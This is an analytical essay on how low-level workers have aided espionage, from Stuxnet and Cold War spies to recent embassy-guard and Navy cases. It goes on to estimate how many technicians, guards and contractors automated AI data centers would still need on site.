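Van Sabben would have been useful because he had a technical background, did business in Iran and was married to an Iranian woman, so his visits needed little explanation. According to one of the newspaper's sources, whose account SecurityWeek summarizes, in 2007 he installed a water pump at Natanz that carried the software. Connecting the pump would have allowed the software to spread through the plant's network.

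It is uncertain whether Stuxnet arrived in a pump. A plain pump has nowhere to store software, so this one would have needed some kind of electronic controller. Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral student at Erasmus University Rotterdam interviewed in IO+'s *Operation Stuxnet*, said only that the first version required physical access, "possibly by Van Sabben", and might have arrived on a USB stick instead.

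It is unclear whether van Sabben knew what he was carrying. His family said he seemed to panic around the time of the attack, which might mean he knew or had begun to guess. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports that neither he nor the AIVD knew the nature of the software. The Dutch government's role is in dispute. *The Stuxnet Operation*, by researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam, argues that the Dutch intelligence services are unlikely to have acted independently. Van Sabben cannot settle the matter because he died in a motorcycle crash in Dubai, according to Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes*.

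Stuxnet disabled nearly a thousand centrifuges. It had at least two versions that worked in different ways, so van Sabben may have had no part in some of that damage. If the account is broadly right, though, he needed only to get a piece of equipment through the gate and connect it. The people who wrote the software supplied all the knowledge of centrifuges, and their code could keep working after he left.

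Intelligence services had long recognized that a worker could be useful for access alone. A CIA manual on Soviet espionage, quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, warned that the KGB was especially interested in the Marines who guarded American embassies. These guards often had access to safe combinations and sometimes stood night duty alone. A recruited guard could also plant microphones and transmitters without needing to understand what they picked up.

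### The five things a worker can supply

A worker can supply a description, a copy, a key, entry for a device, or sabotage. Of these, the value of a description depends most directly on how much the worker understands, and a well-informed worker's description can be worth a great deal. Ronald Pelton, who had written NSA's manual on Soviet cipher systems, had a nearly photographic memory. He resigned from the agency in 1979 and then sold the KGB what he knew for $35,000. His first questioners, in 1980, spent 44 hours with him but learned less than they might have because they had no expertise in codebreaking. In 1983 a skilled interrogator got him to reveal almost everything about his job. The National Archives history ranks the damage he did above that done by some far more famous spies.

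Supplying copies or keys depends much more on what the worker can reach than on what the worker knows. A copy stays useful as long as its information is relevant, but a key works only for messages sent while it was in force, so Walker had to keep supplying new ones. A worker who gets a device into a site may be helping to sabotage it, as at Natanz, but the device can also be a microphone. Workers can also commit sabotage without a device. Cutting a cable takes very little knowledge, but causing damage that looks like an ordinary fault takes a lot, unless someone else has built that knowledge into a device.

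| What the worker supplies | What the worker has to understand | Harm in the known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Enough to notice what matters and explain it | Greenglass saved the Soviet bomb program a few months at most; Koval's effect is unknown. Pelton, who understood far more, badly damaged NSA's work against Soviet ciphers. |
| Copy | Where the secret is kept and how to copy it unnoticed | Vanunu revealed the scale of Israel's arsenal and Snowden revealed NSA surveillance, both through the press. How much either harmed national security is disputed. |
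| Key | Which item is the key, and when he can be alone with it | Walker's ring let the Soviets read US Navy messages for about 17 years. The claim of a million messages is unconfirmed. |
| Entry for a device | How to get it inside and connected, but not what it does | Van Sabben reportedly brought Stuxnet into Natanz. No court or government has established this publicly. |
| Sabotage | Little for crude damage, much more for damage that looks accidental | Stuxnet disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges. Van Sabben's share of that is unknown, and software did the damage. |

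## How such workers are recruited and caught

A foreign intelligence service usually recruits a worker in several steps. It spots someone with access to something valuable and approaches that person on a pretext. The recruiter works out what the person wants, asks for a first delivery that seems harmless, pays for it and keeps asking for more. Many spies skip the early steps by offering their services, as Walker did at the Soviet embassy.

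### The approach

In the 1940s the Soviets found technicians mainly through people who already knew them, as they found Greenglass through Rosenberg. The method was slow, but the Soviets knew their candidates' politics before approaching them.

Intelligence officers can now look for recruits online. Jinchao Wei was a machinist's mate, a sailor who looks after engines and other machinery, on the USS *Essex*, a US Navy ship that resembles a small aircraft carrier. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*, a Chinese intelligence officer contacted him on social media on 14 February 2022, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. This cover gave the officer an innocent reason to ask about ships. Eight days later Wei told a friend in the Navy that his new contact would pay $500 and wanted him to walk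 the pier every day to see which ships were in port. Wei said it was obviously espionage, and the friend suggested deleting the contact. The next day Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app he thought was safer and began spying.

In 2020 a worker at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada turned down a much bigger offer. The recruiter was Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian whose group wanted to extort money from the company. No one has shown that he was working for a government. Pressman (2020), in *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions from Tesla*, describes the approach from court documents. Kriuchkov had met the worker years earlier and got back in touch by WhatsApp on 16 July. He flew in two weeks later and spent a few days sightseeing with the worker. On 3 August, over dinner and many rounds of drinks, he explained what he wanted. The worker would install data-stealing software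 on Tesla's network from a thumb drive or an email attachment, while the group flooded Tesla's computers with internet traffic as a diversion. The worker needed only to get the software inside, as van Sabben reportedly did at Natanz.

The worker told the company, which called the FBI, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. FBI agents then listened in on further meetings. On 18 August Kriuchkov offered $1 million, payable after the installation, and the next day he had the worker set up a Bitcoin wallet. On 21 August he gave the worker a phone on which the group would signal that it was ready. The FBI arrested him soon afterwards. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to time served, followed by deportation. The Independent puts the bribe at $500,000, but the Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy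 to Introduce Malware* also gives $1 million.

The Navy had recently trained Wei to recognize foreign recruiters, and he recognized this one, so ignorance doesn't explain why he said yes. Money doesn't explain it well either, because the Tesla worker refused Kriuchkov's offer of about eighty times what Wei earned from spying in 18 months. Two cases can't show why one person refuses and another accepts. Refusals also tend to stay private unless they lead to an arrest, so nobody knows how common they are.

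### Guards who volunteered

David Smith, a British security guard at his country's embassy in Berlin, chose for himself whom to spy for. The judge who sentenced him found that he began collecting material in 2018 (Wall, 2023, *R -v- David Smith*). Smith went into offices at night, when everyone else had gone home, and photographed documents on desks and in drawers. Several were marked secret, including a report to the prime minister. He also filmed the nameplates on office doors and then the view from the window, so that a viewer could tell where each room was.

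In May 2020 Smith wrote anonymously to a Russian military attaché, enclosing a booklet with the names, jobs and some contact details of embassy staff, and promised more. That November he sent another attaché photographs of staff on which he had written their personal details. Wall was sure that Smith also set up regular contact with someone at the Russian embassy during 2020, but could not establish how often Smith delivered anything.

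The guard at the US embassy in Oslo, a Norwegian in his twenties, also volunteered to spy. He was studying for a degree in security and preparedness, according to ABC News' *A Norwegian student has been arrested on charges of spying*. He approached Russian intelligence, met his contact in Serbia in 2024, and then approached the Iranians. Between March and November of that year he supplied floor plans and security routines, according to The National's *Former guard at US embassy in Norway spied for Iran and Russia* (2025). He also passed on the names, addresses, phone numbers and license plates of diplomats and employees, and of their spouses and children. The court thought that someone could use this information to physically attack them.

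None of this was necessarily secret. His lawyer says the appeals court accepted that he had never held or passed on confidential material, but ruled that collecting information to hand it over was still a crime. The guard testified that he had embellished some of his reports to make them more interesting. An intelligence service that relies on a guard for gossip about visitors has no easy way to tell which parts he made up.

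A volunteer has to prove he is genuine, because the officer who opens an anonymous letter may reasonably suspect a trap. Smith's staff booklet helped because the Russians presumably already knew some of the people in it and could check part of it at once. Walker's first key list had served the same purpose.

### Keeping the deliveries coming

Katherine Herbig, who researches espionage for the US Defense Department, describes an unusually complete example of how requests escalate in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017). The recruiter was Tai-Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who worked for a Chinese intelligence contact. Kuo befriended Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, took him to restaurants and paid for his gambling in Las Vegas. He then asked for public reports, and later for restricted and classified ones. Kuo said the material was going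 to Taiwan. Intelligence officers call this kind of deception about the recipient a false flag. Jerry Whitworth said he had believed something similar about Walker's customers.

Kuo recruited James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, by paying him $800 to $1,500 apiece for opinion papers on Asia. Fondren wrote thirty of them between 1997 and 2008, and some of those he wrote after returning to government work contained secrets. Herbig cites research suggesting that small favors work because people feel obliged to return them, often without thinking about it.

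Bergersen and Fondren had far more senior jobs than Wei, but the requests made to Wei grew in much the same way. He started with photographs of the *Essex* and the positions of ships. He later sold about 60 technical and operating manuals for systems such as steering, weapons control and the aircraft elevators, at least 30 of them in one of his larger thefts. Because he had access to restricted Navy computers, he could send thousands of pages, whereas Greenglass had sketched the parts that came to his bench.

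Wei's handler, whom he called "Big Brother Andy", gave him a new phone and computer, had him delete messages and accounts, and used online drops that vanished after 72 hours. Wei wrote receipts by hand to get paid. A handler could use such receipts to threaten a spy with exposure, although there is no sign that Andy did so.

Threats seem to be rare. Herbig found that coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 Americans in the study, and all five started before 1980. Money and friendliness are usually enough to keep a spy working. Andy also offered Wei and his mother a trip to China.

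### Belief, family and money

Rank made little difference to motive among the atomic spies. The physicists Fuchs and Hall and the technicians Greenglass and Koval all sympathized with the Soviet Union. Family mattered more among the technicians. Greenglass was recruited through his wife and brother-in-law, and Seborer probably belonged to the same group as two of his brothers. Greenglass also took $700 in 1945, but he had agreed to spy before anyone paid him.

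Herbig's study covers people who began spying or committing related offenses from 1947 onward, so it leaves out the atomic spies. It comes from a Defense Department research center set up because of the Walker case. Researchers used public records to assign each person a main motive. Herbig admits this takes judgment, especially where the only evidence is what the spy said after being caught.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
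|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Grievance, usually at work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Wish to please someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |

The link between low rank and a particular motive is clearest in the figures for the 1980s, when many young enlisted men tried to sell secrets for cash and mostly failed. The later rise in loyalty to another country or cause as a motive is partly a product of how Herbig counted, because prosecutors had begun to bring more cases over leaks, illegal exports and work for foreign governments. Even so, the rise casts doubt on the common idea that spies used to act from belief and now do it for money.

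Both embassy guards had political motives and took money. Smith's colleagues had heard him criticize Britain and thought he sympathized with President Putin, and Wall concluded that these feelings were the direct cause of his crimes. But the Russians paid him, and CPS's *Embassy employee convicted of spying for the Russian State* (2023) summarizes his motives as "greed and a hatred of our country". The Oslo guard said he was protesting against American support for Israel in Gaza, but he accepted €10,000 from the Russians and 0.17 bitcoin from the Iranians, worth about $10,000 at typical prices that year.

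Spies can also value money as a sign of success. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who made more than a million dollars by spying, later said that what mattered to him was that the money showed he was not a failure. A machinist whose officers overlook him may feel the same way, and a handler's praise could then matter to him nearly as much as the payments.

### What spying paid and what it cost

| Worker | How contact began | Payment | Period | Outcome |
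|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinchao Wei, US Navy machinist's mate | Chinese officer found him on social media | Over $12,000 | March 2022 to August 2023 | 200 months in prison |
| David Smith, British embassy guard in Berlin | He wrote to Russian attachés | Unknown; he had €800 saved | Collecting from 2018, delivering from May 2020, until August 2021 | 13 years 2 months in prison |
| US embassy guard in Oslo | He approached the Russians, then the Iranians | €10,000 and 0.17 bitcoin | March to November 2024 | 3 years 6 months in prison after appeal |
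| Tesla factory worker in Nevada | An acquaintance got in touch | Refused about $1 million | July to August 2020 | Recruiter served his time in custody and faced deportation |

Prison sentences vary more than the payments do. The Oslo court sentenced the embassy guard to three years and seven months in October 2025, when prosecutors had asked for more than six years. An appeals court cut one month from the sentence in September 2026, and his lawyer expected to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to *US Embassy security guard loses his appeal of espionage charges* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Wenheng Zhao, another sailor charged on the same day as Wei, pleaded guilty and received a little over two years, Defense News reported. Wei went to trial on a charge of espionage, which carries much heavier penalties, and the jury convicted him of that and five other crimes.

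Smith had previously needed to make significant withdrawals from his bank account to cover his living expenses. He stopped making them, which helped Wall conclude that he was being paid for spying. The payments were not life-changing, but by the time Smith was sentenced, his spying had cost his employer £820,000 for overhauling the embassy's procedures and dealing with the danger to its staff.

Most spies seem to earn little from espionage, judging by Herbig's figures. Of the 172 Americans whose payment is known, 94 received nothing, about half of them because the authorities intercepted them before they could deliver. Only four, including Walker, made a million dollars or more, and none of them started after 1989. Wei's $12,000 falls in the most common range for those who were paid, $10,000 to $99,999.

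### Rank, clearance and the missing cases

Many known spies held low ranks. Of the 85 in Herbig's study who were in uniform, 54 held one of the six lowest enlisted grades, and only ten were officers. These figures show that low rank didn't prevent people from spying. They don't show that a private is more likely to spy than a colonel, because the military has far more enlisted people than officers.

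A security clearance was not essential either. Sixty-two of the 209 had none when they began, and the share without one rose from 18 percent in the earliest period to 43 percent in the latest. Twenty-one of the 62 worked with an accomplice who had access, while others passed unclassified information or relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. Five stole classified material. Those from after 1990 include a truck driver, a pizza parlor clerk, and someone who took menial jobs in order to watch military bases.

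Of the 207 spies whose way into espionage is known, 120 volunteered. Friends or relatives recruited 30 of the other 87, as in the Walker and Greenglass families. Employers who mainly warn staff about foreign strangers would miss both groups.

These figures cover only the people whom the authorities discovered and made public, a limit Herbig acknowledges. More than half the volunteers whose method is known contacted a foreign embassy, although the FBI is well known to watch the entrances of the embassies they are most likely to approach. A clumsy volunteer is therefore more likely to enter the statistics than a careful one, so the real proportion of amateurs is probably lower than the study implies.

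The same problem affects the apparent fall in long spying careers. The share lasting five years or more fell from 37 percent in the first period to 18 percent in the third, which Herbig calls heartening. But someone who began in 2008 and was still spying undetected in 2015 would not be in the data. Marta Velazquez, a US government lawyer, had been a Cuban agent for about 30 years before the case against her became public in 2013.

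Newer American data are limited. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) extends the record to 2019 but focuses on the risk from immigration. Herbig's breakdown by rank and clearance is still more useful for judging ordinary workers.

### How investigators found them

American codebreakers read enough of the wartime Soviet cables to make Fuchs a suspect. He confessed in January 1950 and helped the FBI identify Gold as his courier. Gold confessed in May and described a soldier he had met in Albuquerque, which led agents to Greenglass. Greenglass confessed in June and named Rosenberg, who admitted nothing.

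The cables also identified Hall. He denied everything when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government did not want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages, so he was never charged. The informant's tip about Seborer came after he, like Koval, had left the country. Greenglass was the only one of the three technicians the government could prosecute, and it caught him through other spies' mistakes and confessions, not through anything his supervisors noticed.

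Later cases often began with someone who knew the spy. Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI. Vitaly Yurchenko, the KGB defector, gave the lead that exposed Ronald Pelton. FBI agents found Kuo's name in an address book while secretly searching the home of another suspected Chinese agent. They later arrested Kuo at Fondren's house, which led them to investigate Fondren.

Herbig counted 258 known uses of detection methods, as investigators often used several on one person. Surveillance accounts for 83 of them and tips for 71. Investigators usually start watching someone because of an earlier clue, so the surveillance figure is of little use in determining what first exposed these spies, and the authorities often keep that secret. A miscellaneous group of 43 includes polygraph tests, video monitoring, checks on finances, and accidents such as police finding evidence while investigating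 a different crime.

Stings mostly provide evidence against people already under suspicion. In August 2021 a British agent visited the Berlin embassy posing as Dmitry, a Russian who wanted to pass secrets to Britain. Smith was asked to photocopy one of Dmitry's documents and kept an extra copy. He also kept the packaging of a SIM card that an embassy employee had given Dmitry, and over two days he filmed the security footage of the visit, focusing on Dmitry's face. If Dmitry had been a real informant, Smith might have got him killed. A hidden camera recorded Smith at the screens saying "this'll do, I'll get the rest tomorrow".

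The British authorities had suspected Smith since late 2020 or early 2021, but they did not tell the court why. By then his colleagues had heard his opinions, and he had been collecting documents for at least two years. Wei had told a friend about the espionage before it had properly begun. The FBI has also kept secret how it found him. When Wei was sentenced, an FBI official said that some of the bureau's work against Chinese intelligence could not be made public. Neither case shows that a routine check at work raised the alarm, although one may have.

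### What headcount does to the odds

The chance that a site contains at least one spy depends heavily on how many people work there. Suppose each worker has the same probability *p* of becoming a spy, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance that a particular worker stays loyal is 1 − *p*, the chance that all *n* workers do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so

chance of at least one spy = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

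| Probability for each worker | 100 workers | 2,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% |

The wartime record fits the middle row surprisingly well. The Special Engineer Detachment had just over 3,000 soldiers across the Manhattan Project, and three are known to have spied: Greenglass, Seborer and Koval. Two of the three were among the detachment's 1,823 soldiers at Los Alamos. The laboratory's whole technical staff was about 3,000 at the end of the war, and Fuchs and Hall bring the known spies there to four, or one in 750. These rates are a little too high because headcounts at a single moment miss people who came and left, though any undiscovered spies would make the true rates higher.

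Three cases among 3,000 soldiers are also very few to base a rate on, and the true probability could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 350. The 1940s were unusual too, because a determined Soviet service could draw on many Americans who already admired the Soviet Union. Spying seems to be much rarer in ordinary secret work. Herbig knew of 37 Americans who held a clearance and began spying between 1990 and 2015, when several million people had one. That is around 1 in 100,000, which would give a site with 2,000 workers only a 2 percent chance of containing a spy. The risk is probably higher at a site that a foreign government badly wants to get into, but how much higher is a guess.

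It is also a poor assumption that workers become spies independently, since friends and relatives recruit one another. Suppose each of 2,000 workers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. If they act independently, the chance of at least one spy is 86 percent. If they come in 1,000 pairs whose members always both spy or both stay loyal, it falls to 63 percent. The expected number of spies is still two, but a site with any spies now has at least two.

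A more serious problem is that *p* may change with *n*. An intelligence service with limited time and money can concentrate its approaches on a small workforce. If it puts as much effort into 100 workers as it would have put into 2,000, each of them might face twenty times the pressure. Raising *p* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 makes the chance of at least one spy among the 100 about 87 percent, which cancels the benefit of having fewer people. Nobody has to approach volunteers, so their number should fall roughly in proportion to the workforce. Since more than half of the spies Herbig studied were volunteers, a smaller staff should still reduce the risk, though probably by less than the formula suggests.

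## Who would still work at an automated AI laboratory

A smaller workforce should lower the chance that a site has a spy in it, so the risk at an automated laboratory depends partly on which jobs the AI systems take over. These systems replace people who write code, plan experiments and read results. The laboratory still needs people to look after its doors, pumps and cables and to repair thousands of machines, and the number of these workers depends mainly on how much equipment there is. A company that uses AI agents for its research will probably want more chips, so some of these crews may grow while the research staff shrinks.

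### The jobs that remain

| Worker | What the worker handles | Time near the running machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data-hall technician | Servers and the chips, memory and power supplies inside them | Every shift |
| Network and cabling staff | Switches, fiber cables, and the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light | Most shifts |
| Electrician or cooling mechanic | Power feeds, generators, pumps and coolant pipes, some of which run right up to the racks | Maintenance and faults |
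| Visiting engineer from an equipment maker | Boards and racks that the local staff can't fix | When a repair calls for it |
| Guard | Doors, badges, cameras and visitor records | Patrols, day and night |
| Cleaner | Floors and surfaces in offices and sometimes in the halls | Regular rounds |
| Disk handler | Failed or retired drives, from the rack to the shredder | When a drive comes out |
| Builder | The next hall, including its wiring, locks and cameras | Little, if the site keeps the halls apart |
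| Security engineer | Encryption keys, administrator accounts and lists of who may enter what | Rarely |

Security engineers can do most of their work from a desk. Servers contain a small management chip that lets an administrator remotely restart the machine, change its startup settings and update its built-in software. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that this chip works independently of the server's operating system. A few people with the right credentials can therefore control thousands of servers without entering a data hall.

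Most of the others have to work on site, and some of their posts must be filled around the clock. Each of those posts takes 168 hours of work a week, which is 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. A site with ten such posts, counting guards and control-room operators, needs about fifty people to fill them, however few researchers it employs.

### Why the machines need hands

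Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly. The chips in a large training run usually work in step, so one broken server can stop all of them until software brings in a spare and restarts the run from its last saved copy.

Software also repairs many faults. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes the usual process, in which a failed server first goes through automated tests and fixes, and a person works on it only if those fail. At IBM the most common fault was a connection inside the server that had dropped to a lower speed. Resetting it, often with a restart, worked at least 95 percent of the time, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024).

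*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs machines with faults that a restart can't fix, such as a broken board. Software tests the machine for many hours. An AI model then identifies which of its more than 100 replaceable parts is probably at fault and prescribes an action. If the suspected part is the processor, a technician first unplugs and reconnects it. If the machine still fails its tests, the technician replaces the processor, and after that the motherboard.

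Google had run this system for six months in more than 50 clusters, and compared it with its older hand-written rules on live machines. The system cut the average repair time by 18.3 percent on machines with Nvidia's H100 chips and by 16.1 percent on those with one of Google's own chips. The H100 result is much less certain, since it rests on only 225 repairs, compared with 2,567 for the Google chip. The system also diagnosed 94 percent of the H100 cases and 83 percent of the others without an expert.

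At Google, AI has taken over much of the thinking in the technician's job, but not the physical work. Greenglass had to ask scientists what a part was for. A technician who follows the system's instructions can replace a part without knowing why it failed or what the machine was computing.

People still diagnose the hardest faults. Numerical errors interrupted one of Meta's training jobs 37 times, according to Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Some of the errors came from chips that returned wrong results without reporting a fault. Engineers traced the interruptions to seven servers, in searches that took from several hours to several days. In one case, they found the fault because 32 of the model's two trillion values had jumped abruptly. AI agents may well take over this diagnosis, since checking on training runs is what OpenAI's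 agents already do best, but someone would still have to remove the faulty server.

### Repairs at a cluster of 100,000 chips

Published failure rates differ by about a factor of ten. Over two years, an average of 2 percent of IBM's servers crashed each month, and 5 percent in the worst case. IBM's servers hold eight chips each, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 12,500 of them, and

12,500 × 0.02 = 250 crashes a month, or about 8 a day.

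Meta's rates are higher. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 chips, and put the rate for 100,000 chips at one failure every 18 minutes. Pattabiraman and colleagues cite an earlier Meta run for the Llama 3 models, which used about 16,000 chips and failed 466 times in 54 days.

| Source of the rate | All failures a day at 100,000 chips | Hardware failures a day |
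|---|---|---|
| IBM, average month | not given | 8 |
| IBM, worst case | not given | 21 |
| Meta, job on 32,000 chips | 29 | 22 |
| Meta, Llama 3 run on 16,000 chips | 54 | 42 |
| Meta, rate at 100,000 chips | 80 | 62 |

The last three rows assume that 78 percent of failures come from hardware, the share Meta found in both of the smaller jobs. The row for 32,000 chips also assumes eight chips to a server. Simple scaling from that job gives 29 failures a day for 100,000 chips, far fewer than the 80 Meta reports. One possible reason is that a cluster of that size has to spread over several buildings, which adds network equipment that can fail.

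Not all of these failures would require a technician at the rack. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 406 of 678 interruptions, or 60 percent, to components such as memory, chips, drives and cables. That share slightly overstates the need for repairs, because a bug in the drives' built-in software caused some of the failures. At 80 failures a day, a 60 percent share would mean 48 repairs. IBM's crashes mostly did need a new part or a visit from the manufacturer, so 8 a day is a reasonable lower estimate.

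The number of machines out of service gives a rough check. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) includes a 160-day record from a cluster of 2,880 chips, in which 3.83 percent of the servers were faulty at any given time. In a cluster of 12,500 servers that would be 479. If the total stays steady,

repairs per day = servers out of service ÷ days each one is out.

Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, found that the simplest repair tickets at one large operator took 5.5 days to resolve, which would mean 87 repairs a day. The most complex, in which a fault had spread from the hardware through every layer of software above it, took 36.5 days. An average of two weeks would mean 34 repairs a day. The same operator logged 72,550 tickets in four years for one type of AI machine, or about 50 a day. That total gives no rate per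 chip, but it shows that such repairs are routine.

Network links add to the work, though estimates of how much vary widely. *MCCL* (2026) repeats a well-known calculation that if links last five years on average, a network of 100,000 would have one failure every 26 minutes, or about 55 a day. The five-year life is only an assumption. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 percent of such links failed in a month at Alibaba, a rate that would produce about two failures a day among 100,000 links. The second estimate deserves more weight because it is based on measured failures.

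A small crew can handle ten to fifty repairs a day. If each repair needs two 90-minute visits, because the first fix often fails, and a technician does six hours of hands-on work per shift, fifty repairs a day take 25 technicians, or 35 on the payroll to cover weekends. Ten repairs a day take about seven on the payroll. These assumptions are guesses, and the totals leave out the people who install new machines and manage spare parts. The estimate suggests a laboratory could keep a huge cluster running with dozens of repair technicians, each of whom opens servers several times a week.

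### Contractors, builders and neighbors

Some of the people who do this work are not the laboratory's own employees. IBM's staff could change the memory themselves, but when the board that holds the chips failed, the manufacturer usually had to fix or replace the system. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes handing some faults to vendors. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of around 2,000 chips where repairs were delayed mainly by the outside chip supplier's servicing schedule. A laboratory that wants its machines back quickly has a reason to let in whichever engineer the manufacturer sends, without much delay.

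Contractors also do ordinary maintenance. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) write that staff constantly swap servers and are often local people on short contracts, though they give no figure. Shah, a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman are arguing for tighter rules, but Guo and Tomlinson also include contractors among the insiders who could abuse their access.

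Shah and Feldman are mainly worried about shared buildings. In colocation, several companies rent racks in the same facility and share its power supply, cooling system and network links. More than nine in ten of the world's public data centers work this way, but they hold only about a fifth of global computing capacity. This suggests that the biggest installations, where a leading developer would train its models, mostly have a building to themselves. Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant, but they name no case where this has happened. The risk looks more realistic for smaller deployments abroad, where space is scarce and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are.

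A tenant in such a building also has to accept the landlord's choice of guards, electricians and cleaners. A laboratory with its own building may still have outsiders on site, because large campuses are built in stages. SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says* (2026) reports that panelists at that year's ISC West, a security trade show, described sites where one half was running customers' work while thousands of contractors built the other half. "You've got 5 to 7,000 workers on these sites," said Glenn Lemke of the security installer Pavion. Lemke did not name the sites, and the figure is one contractor's estimate for some of the largest projects.

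Even so, building a site of that size would take far more people than repairing the finished halls. Many of them come from other parts of the country, since two-thirds of new data centers are, according to the panel, in remote places where skilled workers are hard to find. Lemke also mentioned badges that stay active after their holders finish the job. Some of these workers install the security equipment itself, and a technician who gets one detail wrong may repeat the error 60 or 70 times before anyone notices.

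Construction crews leave when the work ends, but a company that keeps adding capacity may have builders on its campus for years. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Hyperion project alone will cover about four times the area of Central Park.

### Robots and designs that need fewer people

Robots could shrink several of these groups. Those already in use mostly patrol, take readings such as temperature, and let remote experts look at equipment, according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026). Spot, a four-legged patrol robot, costs $175,000 to $300,000, according to *Fortune* magazine, and its seller estimates that it pays for itself within two years. At ISC West, David Fortune of the company Plugout said he had seen little AI used to protect data centers and was "still not sold" on it.

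*Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026), an article on the trade site RoboticsTomorrow, mentions machines that Amazon uses to process old data-center hardware. Such machines could take over some of the disk handlers' work. The article also reports that Google announced in 2024 that it had just begun to deploy robots in its data centers. An autonomous drilling robot from the toolmaker DeWalt worked at ten times human speed on ten phases of data-center construction.

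Repair automation is further behind. Microsoft Research has built robots that can plug in transceivers, handle cables and clean optical fiber. According to Microsoft, one uses cameras to find its way through tangled cables and grips a single transceiver while trying not to disturb those around it. The researchers want data centers that can maintain themselves, but wrote that they were "at the very start of this journey", according to Datatechvibe's *Microsoft Research Details Early-Stage Modular Robotics For Data Centres*. They doubt that humanoid robots will suit most of the work and prefer specialized machines. Meta has tested motorized carts that move loaded racks weighing up to 1,500 kilograms, TechRadar reports in *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. The carts reduce physical strain on workers but don't make repairs.

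A laboratory could also manage with fewer people by leaving broken parts unrepaired for longer. Google already does this to some extent. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) explains that optical switches can connect blocks of 64 chips from anywhere in the system, so the machine keeps running when some blocks have failed. Meta has tested a training method that restarts only the group of chips containing the fault while the other groups carry on. In a test on about 98,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues found that it shortened the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three.

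These designs make a repair less urgent, so technicians can do several in one visit at a time the laboratory chooses. They don't remove the need for repairs. If 2 percent of servers fail each month and nobody fixes them, the share still working after a year is

0.98¹² = 78 percent.

If no one repaired failed servers, 54 percent would still be working after a year at IBM's worst failure rate of 5 percent a month. IBM keeps about a tenth of its servers as spares, which would last two months at that rate and five months at 2 percent. Even at the lower rate, a company would lose about a fifth of its chips every year. Few companies would accept that to keep technicians out, though one that expected a serious attempt at theft might consider it.

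RAND, an American research organization, has proposed a site that would accept some of these drawbacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility with one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. It would meet Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND author and a consultant, lists the design choices for an AI data center of this kind, including "minimal on-site presence", tight limits on what may enter, and a service that can run intermittently and tolerate delays. Because the service can go offline for a while, the data center doesn't need a technician available at all hours.

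RAND's researchers believe that companies could build such a site now with proven technology, but it remains a proposal. The site is designed to run finished models, with fixed software and little contact with the outside. An automated laboratory would be hard to run this way because it would constantly train new models and change its software. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that its constraints rule out general use. A laboratory could still keep its most valuable finished models in a building like this and do its research elsewhere.

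The most extreme proposal puts the data center in orbit, where nobody could walk in. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes how robots would do the repairs. It estimates 70 replacements a year for each megawatt of capacity, or about 190 a day for a one-gigawatt station. The plan still calls for warehouses, repair shops and technical staff, so part of the maintenance workforce would work elsewhere.

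### A larger share of the people near the models

Research staff at an AI company usually outnumber the people who handle its machines, or at least have far more to do with its models. Automation could reverse this even if the company hired no more site staff. Suppose 1,000 researchers and engineers work with a company's models, and 250 technicians, guards, mechanics and security engineers look after the sites where the models run. The site staff make up 20 percent of the total. If AI systems cut the 1,000 to 100 and nothing else changes, the site staff's share rises to 71 percent. If robots and better designs then halve the site staff, their share is still 56 percent.

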